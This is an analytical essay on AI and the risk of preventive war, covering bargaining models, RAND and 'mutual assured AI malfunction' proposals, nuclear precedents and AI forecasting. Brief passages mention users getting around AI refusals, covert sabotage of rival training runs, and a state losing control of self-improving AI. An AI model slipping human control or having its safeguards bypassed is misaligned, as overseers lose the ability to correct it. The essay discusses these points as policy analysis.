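Sacrifices meant to show peaceful intent would do little to reassure the rival. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating the rival and a peaceful one would gain nothing. To avoid a preventive war, the peaceful government would give up as much as 20 and the aggressive one as much as 120. The aggressive government would match any sacrifice the peaceful one was willing to make, so the rival could not use it to tell them apart.

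A penalty that the United States suffers only if it breaks its promise would work better, but in this example the penalty has to be at least 100. Damage to the country's reputation would probably be a much smaller penalty. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

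The penalty could instead be the loss of something valuable that the United States hands over in advance. Patell and Guest suggest placing many American AI chips in a country outside American control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. Cash would work less well, because AI might make the United States so rich that it would hardly miss even a huge sum. The United States might seize the chips as part of its attack, but it would then have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time.

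Domestic law could add some protection. Congress might require the president to consult it before a first strike, but a narrowly worded law could fail to cover an AI-run attack. A 2014 bill that never passed covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack could be over in a day and involve no soldiers. A president could also claim, as the Obama administration did over Libya, that such an attack did not count as hostilities. Secret operations are even harder to control, because a president can hide them from Congress for a long time.

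Other proposals would make aggression technically impossible. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But users often find ways around such refusals, and a rival would also need proof that the United States had no secret AI without the restriction. Even an AI system that refused all military work could make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

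Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", an idea Drexler proposed in 1987 for weapons that can only defend. An interceptor might work only over its owner's territory, or only after an attack had begun. The first rule is simpler, because the weapon needs only its own location. The second requires the weapon to detect an attack, but the owner might fake one to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. The shields would also not reassure anyone if the owner kept a large ordinary arsenal beside them.

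A related mechanism would automatically punish a first strike, for example by cutting the power to the attacker's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar "snapback" mechanism, which restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A mechanism that shut down a country's defences would need a far more reliable trigger, because an enemy could set it off with false evidence and then attack.

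A dominant state could most easily abandon the measures that a government could adopt now, such as public promises and new laws. A later president could reverse them even if the one who adopted them was sincere. Sturdier measures need technology that does not yet exist, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. They hope instead to combine several weak measures, which might be enough to keep an uncertain rival from attacking.

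### Sharing the protection

A dominant state could also share its defences, which would turn defensive dominance into a defence advantage for all. In the first table, the settlement would change from one that gives A at least 85 per cent to one in which neither side can gain by attacking.

In the 1980s, Ronald Reagan offered to share with the Soviet Union the technology behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against nuclear missiles. When he repeated the offer at Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not even share equipment for dairies. Reagan may well have meant the offer, but he could not have bound his successors to hand over the technology years later.

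Sharing missile defences also has military drawbacks. A rival that receives a shield can study it for weaknesses, and the sensors that guide interceptors can also guide attacking missiles. If every state could stop nuclear missiles but not tanks, weak countries such as North Korea would be easier to invade. Shared missile defences would therefore make war less likely only if weak states could also stop a ground invasion.

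Computer security is easier to share, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A state that publishes a repair loses a way into its rivals' networks but also makes its own more secure. Under Amodei's 2026 plan, coalition members would build cyberdefences together. Sharing some of that work with China would give up little military advantage and might reduce its fear of the coalition.

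Mazarr, of RAND, suggests in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also suggests that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, and keep investing so that it does not fall far behind. Mazarr doubts that either country will suddenly become dominant. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and he expects new discoveries to take years to become usable weapons. Amodei thinks a runaway lead is possible because each generation of AI can help to build the next. If Mazarr is right, rivals will probably have time to develop their own defences before anyone can safely attack them.

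## Fear of a rival's lead in AI as a reason to attack

If one state's lead in AI could grow until nobody could catch up, nothing would force it to keep a promise of restraint later. Its rivals might therefore start a preventive war while they still had a chance of winning.

### When a shift in power leads to war

Robert Powell's article *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) sets out how large a shift in power must be before no bargain can prevent a war. In a simple version of the model, states A and B dispute a stake that yields v a year to whoever holds it. Both value a benefit next year at a fraction d of the same benefit now, so holding the stake forever is worth v/(1 − d). A war permanently decides who holds the stake, and it costs A an amount C_A and B an amount C_B. A wins with probability p if they fight this year and a higher probability q if they fight in any later year.

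If B attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p)·v/(1 − d) − C_B

If B waits, A can give it at most this year's whole yield, v. From next year A can get q·v/(1 − d) − C_A by fighting, and nothing it promises today will make it accept less. B can hope for at most the rest of the stake, so waiting is worth no more to B than

v + d·[(1 − q)·v/(1 − d) + C_A]

B attacks if war now is worth more than this, which simplifies to

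(d·q − p)·v/(1 − d) > C_B + d·C_A

Suppose v is 10 and d is 0.9, so the stake is worth 100, and A's chance of winning is about to jump from 50 to 80 per cent. The left side, B's gain from fighting now, is 22. If war would cost each state 20, the right side is 38 and the two states can reach a deal. If war would cost each state 10, the right side is 19 and B attacks.

In that case B can expect 40 from war and 37 from the best possible peace. A can also expect 40 from war, instead of the 63 it would have had if B had waited. A would give B another 3 to avoid the war, but it has already offered this year's whole yield, and B can't rely on anything A offers for later years.

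The formula assumes that both states know all the numbers, that power shifts in a single, sudden step, and that A will use its new strength. Above all, it assumes that attacking now would stop the shift. The table changes some of these assumptions.

| What B expects | B's gain from fighting now | If war costs each side 10 | If war costs each side 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning jumps to 80% | 22 | B attacks | Peace is possible |
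| A's chance jumps to 100% | 40 | B attacks | B attacks |
| A's chance jumps to 80%, and an attack is only 50% likely to stop this | 7 | Peace is possible | Peace is possible |
| A's chance rises to 80% in three equal yearly steps | 4 at most in any year | Peace is possible | Peace is possible |

A decisive strategic advantage is like the jump to a 100 per cent chance of winning, which makes B attack even when it would lose a lot by fighting. But even a small doubt about whether the attack would work can remove the motive. If each side would lose 10 in a war and A's chance of winning would jump to 80 per cent, B attacks only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of stopping the shift. Slow change also helps to keep the peace, because A can compensate B a little each year.

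The formula does not include how long A's advantage would last, because A could settle the dispute permanently by fighting during a single year of advantage. Even a short lead is therefore dangerous if a state can use it to win before the lead ends.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested a two-stage version of this game in a laboratory. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought, knowing that its chance of winning would be lower in the second stage. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller or when the rising player could commit to its promises. High costs of fighting almost eliminated these wars, provided the rising player's first offer was generous enough. Communication and repeated play, which the simple formula leaves out, also reduced them. The experiment supports the reasoning, but its players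 risked only a little money, so it can't show how governments would weigh a real war.

### What leaders would have to believe about AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, applies similar reasoning to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables in the paper's framework: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders expect conflict with the rival anyway. The first three correspond to parts of the formula. The fourth includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting.

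For AI, some of the variables favour an attack and others weigh against it. Power could shift very fast if AI systems improved themselves and armies could use the results at once, but slowly if new AI spread through the economy and the armed forces as earlier technologies did. An attack might work badly, because the target state can copy its AI systems to many places and its researchers would survive the loss of a data centre. An attack by the United States or China on the other could lead to nuclear war. Whether leaders regard a clash as inevitable depends on the wider relationship between the states, which AI only partly affects.

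Burdette and Demelash conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. One likely reason for the difference is that a state that already had AGI would expect to lose less in the war. It would also know from experience what its rival was about to gain. However, the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, which is a reason for caution about the second conclusion.

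Leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as the technology. According to the passage quoted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first to develop AGI will stay ahead. Clark sees an awkward choice for government advisers, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also make them readier to attack.

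There is a little evidence that beliefs have this effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants discussed how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that the first state to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. But an aggressive response need not mean a military attack, and people can recommend things in an exercise that they would reject in office.

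Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless.

But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. The crisis is also somewhat reassuring, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers wanted. A government afraid of a rival's AI would also have milder options, such as sanctions or sabotage.

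### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to choose sabotage, and think the threat of it could keep the peace. A state that wanted to dominate the others through AI would not try, because it would expect them to disable its project first. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would first read the AI developer's messages. Hackers or insiders could then secretly sabotage a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that the model performed poorly. The developer might not notice the sabotage, since training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. The state could then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and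 finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The plan relies on AI projects staying easy to attack. Large data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree not to try to protect data centres from attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities exposed. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

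*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should above all deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without people. If this made research ten times as fast, a state could do a decade of AI development in a year. The state could also lose control of the AI it produced, so even an ally might want to stop the project.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller think the threat would not be believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how advanced the other's AI was, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and might act on a false alarm.

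They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose the project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Even with a 60 per cent chance that rivals wreck it, the project is worth 40 on average, twice its cost. In this example, the threat works only if the chance of sabotage is above 80 per cent or if the rivals also destroy other things the state values.

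Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, whether or not governments adopted the plan. They argue that small acts of sabotage could warn a rival that it was going too far, and would force it to divert money from research to protection. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no state has tested where that line is.

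The reply is right that the danger comes from the race itself, but this doesn't show that threats of sabotage would reduce that danger. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weaker than it looks, because a state knows it has done something hostile when it shuts down another's power grid, but might not realise it had crossed a line by slowly automating its AI research.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims about an American lead and gives each a rough probability. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives his estimate of about a 25 per cent chance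 that sabotage would slow AI as the theory predicts. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could include a major war.

Russia might be more dangerous than China. Delaney notes that Russia has little prospect of competing in AI, so it has more reason to stop others. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state like Russia might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia also has the nuclear weapons to discourage retaliation.

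### Whether AI projects should be easy to attack

RAND researchers mostly want to protect AI projects. Clark reports that RAND's study of preventive attack recommends spreading AI work across many well-protected data centres, so that attacking a few of them would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence has been stable because neither side could succeed with a first strike, whereas mutual sabotage would require that both could.

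In the formula, protecting data centres makes an attack less likely to stop the shift and so removes much of the reason to attack. But it also lets the leading state pursue dominance more safely, and, as with a missile shield, a rival might attack before the protection is complete. Delaney says that people who want mutual sabotage to work should oppose the strongest computer security for AI developers, while those who prefer an American lead should support it.

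RAND's game models deal with the decision to race in the first place. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying with less attention to safety. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 40 to the other. At equal speed, each has an even chance of being first, while a country that hurries alone has an 80 per cent chance. If either hurries, both lose the same amount from accidents and misuse.

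| Cost of accidents to each country | Both go slowly | One hurries alone | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 each | 78 for the one that hurries, 42 for the other | 60 each |
| 25 | 70 each | 63 for the one that hurries, 27 for the other | 45 each |

When the loss from accidents is 10, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 60 instead of 70. When the loss is 25, neither gains by hurrying alone, so an agreement to go slowly can hold, but each will still hurry if it expects the other to. This matches the main result of Abraham and colleagues, that greater perceived danger makes cooperation more stable but doesn't guarantee it.

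*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AI rivalry between the United States and China as a game in which each can sabotage the other. Cooperation would bring both countries the most growth, but in the basic game each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes dangers the two countries share, such as losing control of AI.

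In the laboratory experiment by Abbink and colleagues, repeated rounds had the opposite effect and reduced preventive war. The two games have different rules, so neither result refutes the other, but the contrast is a reason not to treat any single model as a forecast. Shared danger could also increase the risk of war, because a state that fears a rival's AI will escape human control has a reason to attack the project even if it trusts the rival's intentions.

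### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar decision many times when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. The table lists well-known cases in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so.

| Date | Possible attacker | Target | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China | Held back | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
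| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Held back | The two governments opened border talks |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Bombed a reactor | Iraq began a larger secret programme |
| Early 1980s | India | Pakistan | Held back | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Held back | A deal froze plutonium production for eight years |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Bombed a reactor | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
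| 2025 | Israel and United States | Iran | Bombed several sites | A larger war began eight months later |

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used statistical analysis of cases from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a nuclear programme if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. So it mattered how threatening the rival seemed, as well as what weapon it was building.

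For the United States, China in 1964 met all three conditions. The two countries had fought in Korea, and the Kennedy administration had sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together against China's nuclear programme. American officials doubted that bombing would do more than delay the programme, and President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. Less than eight years after China's first nuclear test, President Nixon visited Beijing. The shift in power that American leaders had feared happened, but it was much less dangerous than some of them expected.

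In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why states often fear a rival's rise without going to war to prevent it. A state has little reason to start a weapons programme if it knows that its rivals will see the programme and can attack with little harm to themselves. If an attack would do the rivals too much harm, they will tolerate the programme. The danger of war arises when they can't tell whether a programme exists. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over programmes that no longer existed.

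This supports part of the case for mutual sabotage, because a state could be discouraged from seeking dominance if its project is visible and vulnerable. It also supports Mazarr's main worry, because AI capabilities are much harder to see than a reactor. No event comparable to a nuclear test would show that a state had an AI capable of dominating its rivals.

No state has bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed country in peacetime. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, five years after China got the bomb, but did not. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, so this history suggests that neither is likely to fire missiles at the other's data centres. The history is less reassuring about secret sabotage, or about attacks on AI facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Iran hit AI infrastructure in the Gulf in 2026, but in retaliation rather than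 to stop a rival's progress.

India and Pakistan offer a modest precedent for Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, despite fighting at Kargil in 1999. However, a list of data centres would not show what the AI inside them could do.

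### How large AI leads are

If American and Chinese AI are only months apart and stay that way, neither country has much reason for a preventive attack. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that leads in weapons technology have always been temporary and that AI will spread even faster, because rivals can easily copy digital technology. Rendall and colleagues report a similar argument, that spies could quickly erase any lead.

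Public evidence from late 2026 shows that the best AI models lead by only months. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best public models from American companies. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more for war. But the leading companies have stronger models they have not released, so a government that looked only at public models could misjudge the gap.

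RAND (2026) describes competition in AI as five separate races, including races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and use AI throughout the economy. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another. Losses from accidents and misuse also reduce a country's gains, so the country that develops AGI first may not benefit most.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two countries are probably only months apart now, but think an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when AI doubles the speed of its research, and the follower gets the same boost six months later. The follower stays six months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the gap in capability has doubled. If the follower lacks the chips to speed up, after a year the gap equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. Delaney says China's shortage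 of computing power could have this result, even if China steals the best American models.

AI has begun to speed up AI research, but reports differ on how much. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt, but in late November its chief said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. When models tried to invent a better training method in an October test by Epoch AI, one achieved 15 per cent of the improvement from a recent method devised by people, and another achieved 2 per cent.

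These figures suggest acceleration that still depends on people. They also illustrate how hard it would be to tell when an intelligence recursion had begun. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. That share could fall gradually for years without reaching a point where a rival would clearly have to act.

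Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible precaution for a company, but it leaves foreign governments guessing how fast American AI is improving. They may guess too high, particularly when American leaders talk as if winning in AI means winning everything. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence, so American policy aimed at winning such a race could help start one.

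### Agreed limits on AI's abilities

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

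The proposal is mainly about safety, but it could also reduce the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, B attacked when A's chance of winning jumped by 30 points in one year and stayed at peace when it rose by 10 points a year. Agreed limits might turn one large jump into several smaller steps, giving rivals time to respond between them. They would also give governments a clearer warning sign than the start of an intelligence recursion.

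Agreed limits on AI development would work only if the Chinese and American governments both trusted them. An agreement among American companies would not reassure Chinese leaders if the American government could run a secret project, and American leaders would not accept limits that Chinese companies ignored. Inspectors would have to check unreleased models as well as public ones.

Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also expected that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. A company might then make its AI much better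 at hacking or weapons design while its perplexity hardly changed. A rival government that discovered this would have more reason for distrust than if there had been no agreement.

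## Whether better intelligence and prediction would prevent wars

Some wars start because governments misjudge each other's strength and intentions, and AI might help them judge these more accurately. Better intelligence prevents wars most reliably when it brings the two sides' estimates closer together. If only one side has it, or if the other side can falsify it, war may become more likely.

### When both sides expect to win

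The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in the 1970s that wars usually start when two states disagree about which is stronger. Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*. If two states in a dispute each put their own chance of winning a war at 70 per cent, at least one must be wrong, but each bases its demands on its own estimate.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that each will accept | The two minimums added together | Splits that both prefer to war |
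|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 80 | 40–60% |
| 20 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 5 | 65 | 130 | none |

Unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting would exceed 40, no split satisfies both. A forecast that both trusted would remove this problem. If both accepted that the odds were even, they could agree on any split that gave each side between 45 and 55 per cent, even if each would lose only 5 by fighting. The forecast wouldn't have to be right. If it put one state's chance of winning at 60 per cent when the true figure was 50, that state would get better terms than its true odds justified, but the two could still reach a deal.

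A trusted forecast would not solve commitment problems and could make them worse. A state that is sure its rival will be much stronger next year has more reason to attack now than one that only suspects it.

Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2007 that two rational leaders could not both stay optimistic, because a well-informed rival's willingness to fight is a sign of strength. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reply that war can start without both sides preferring it to every available deal. In their model, one state makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival without knowing how strong the rival is.

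Suppose the rival knows whether its chance of winning is 70 or 30 per cent, and war would cost each side 20. Either type of rival would accept an offer of 50, but only a weak one would accept 10. The state making the offer faces the same kind of gamble as one that is unsure of its rival's costs, and it does better to offer 10 if it thinks the chance of a strong rival is below 50 per cent. War happens only when the first state thinks its rival is probably weak and the rival knows it is strong, so both are optimistic about fighting.

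This has an awkward consequence for good but imperfect intelligence. The next table gives the chance of war, again with costs of 20, if the first state receives a report on the rival's strength before making its offer.

| Belief that the rival is strong, before the report | No report | Report right 80% of the time | Report right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 12% | 0.6% |

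Better intelligence makes war much less likely for a state that would otherwise have gambled on its rival being weak. But a cautious state that would have made a generous offer may receive a mistaken report that its rival is weak, and risk war by offering less. Extremely accurate intelligence makes war unlikely in both cases.

Governments can also be unsure how much a dispute matters to them. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a crisis in which two sides hold out while the risk of a disaster grows. Whoever gives in first is safe but loses the prize. They compare a crisis in which each side starts with the same vague idea of what the prize is worth to it with one in which each side knows exactly what the prize is worth to it.

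| Average value of the prize, compared with being safe | Chance of peace if neither knows its own value | Chance of peace if each knows its own value |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 80% | 87% |
| The same | 67% | 79% |
| Five times as much | 29% | 53% |

Peace becomes more likely when both governments better understand what they stand to gain, because a government that discovers it has little to gain will give in sooner, and the crisis ends as soon as either side gives in. A small improvement in only one side's understanding also helps if the two sides started out alike, but it can make peace less likely if they didn't. This knowledge may be easier for AI to supply than knowledge of a rival, because a government can study its own interests without anyone else's cooperation.

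### What spy satellites changed

Reconnaissance satellites are the closest historical test, because they let governments watch military preparations deep inside other countries. In *Spying from Space* (2021), Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared countries with and without such satellites, using records of militarised disputes from 1950 to 2010. Countries with satellites were less likely to suffer a large-scale attack. According to their article for the Lowy Institute, this held after they controlled for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

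Early and Gartzke think satellites help mainly by making surprise attacks harder. An attacker that knows the target can see its troops gathering may give up or try diplomacy, and a target that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first. Making surprise harder is different from getting both sides to agree on who would win a long war, so the study does not directly test mutual optimism.

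The comparison also can't rule out every other cause. The first three countries with reconnaissance satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons, which could have deterred attacks too. And the finding covers only attacks on countries that own satellites, not attacks by them. The United States has some of the best satellites in the world and has attacked other countries many times.

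In *Cold War in Space*, Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues that satellites ended the severe shortage of intelligence that each superpower had faced early in the Cold War. In 1960 many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs helped show the next year that it had very few. Satellites later made arms treaties easier to check, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Better information may also have increased the danger. In October 1961 the American government publicly described its lead, and some historians think this disclosure was one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba a year later.

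Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard test of the idea that better intelligence prevents wars. Weeks beforehand, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could not hide its build-up, and that Vladimir Putin might hesitate because invading without surprise would require a larger force. They also noted that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Many observers thought Putin was bluffing. After he attacked, the two researchers argued in 360info that even a deterrent that usually works will sometimes fail, and that satellite images were helping Ukraine stop the Russian columns. One failure doesn't overturn a statistical pattern, but this was the largest attack in Europe since 1945 and one of the easiest in history to see coming.

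### What rivals would still hide

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, analysts could count Russian tanks but not measure how hard Ukrainians would fight. American officials warned that Kyiv might fall within days, and intelligence chiefs later admitted they had underestimated Ukraine's will to resist. In 2021, they had overestimated the Afghan army's will to fight. AI could look for clues in soldiers' messages, opinion polls and past wars, but people often don't know how they will behave until the fighting starts.

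States also respond to being watched. In 1995 American diplomats used satellite photographs to press India to call off a nuclear test. The photographs showed India what the satellites could see. Three years later it hid its preparations by working largely at night and avoiding the times when satellites passed overhead, and its tests took American intelligence by surprise. The political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori showed in 2008 that states may deliberately create uncertainty about their own strength, even when this risks war. Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to learn how weak Iraq was. The doubt he left about his weapons may have helped deter Iran, but it also helped bring about the American invasion.

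The same motives would make a shared forecast hard to trust. If false data raised a state's forecast chance of winning by ten percentage points, the state could expect its share of the settlement to rise by about ten points too. Each government would therefore suspect the other's data and probably prefer its own system. In principle, a sealed AI system could examine both sides' secrets and publish only the odds, which might have helped Japan convince Russia of its chances of winning in 1904 without revealing its war plan. But both sides would have to trust the system and believe the data were complete, and a state willing to allow that much inspection would already be on much better terms with its rival than most enemies are.

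AI adds to what rivals can't easily see about each other, because a government could know exactly how many chips its rival had and still be wrong about what its AI could do. The size of a country's computing facilities is a rough guide to its AI strength, but Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, lists several ways it can mislead. A company can use a data centre in another country, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better training methods get more out of each chip.

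### When only one side knows

Early and Gartzke argue that satellites, unlike most spying, still work after the target finds out about them. If a state discovers a weakness in its rival's defences by hacking, for example, it can't use the discovery to get a better deal, because the rival would repair the weakness once told about it.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war over it would leave each 5 worse off. One state discovers a secret weakness in its rival that gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 75 from attacking. The rival still thinks the odds are even and insists on at least 45, so no division satisfies both. If the first state reveals the weakness, the rival will fix it and the odds will be even, so the first state does better to keep quiet and attack.

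AI could produce both kinds of knowledge. Software that finds troop movements in commercial satellite images should work like the satellites in Early and Gartzke's study, especially as more countries get access to it. AI that breaks into computer networks is more dangerous, because what it finds loses its value once the target learns of the break-in. A great power with far better AI than a small state might not need a war as much to learn how strong that state is. But it would also know better where to aim, which would make attacking easier.

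### How well AI predicts political and military events

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction markets and regularly updated data, such as counts of violent incidents in armed conflicts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The institute accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

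A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows how far a team of the best AI systems fell behind a team of professional forecasters.

| Season | AI team's score compared with the professionals |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
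| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI system had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that it could not, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

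A leader choosing whether to attack needs a conditional forecast, such as whether the enemy would surrender if its air bases were bombed. This differs from forecasting whether two countries will fight this year because it depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best people. Researchers at the institute are now studying the problem with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

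No one can replay a real war, and wars between major powers are so rare that forecasters get little practice. Suppose one system puts the chance of war in a typical crisis at 1 per cent and another puts it at 3 per cent. Even 100 crises might not show which system was right, because either one war or three could easily occur by chance under both forecasts. The threefold difference would still matter a great deal to a leader weighing the risk of nuclear war.

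Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress, which is what a government worried about a rival's lead most needs to predict. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

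### Better odds and overconfident leaders

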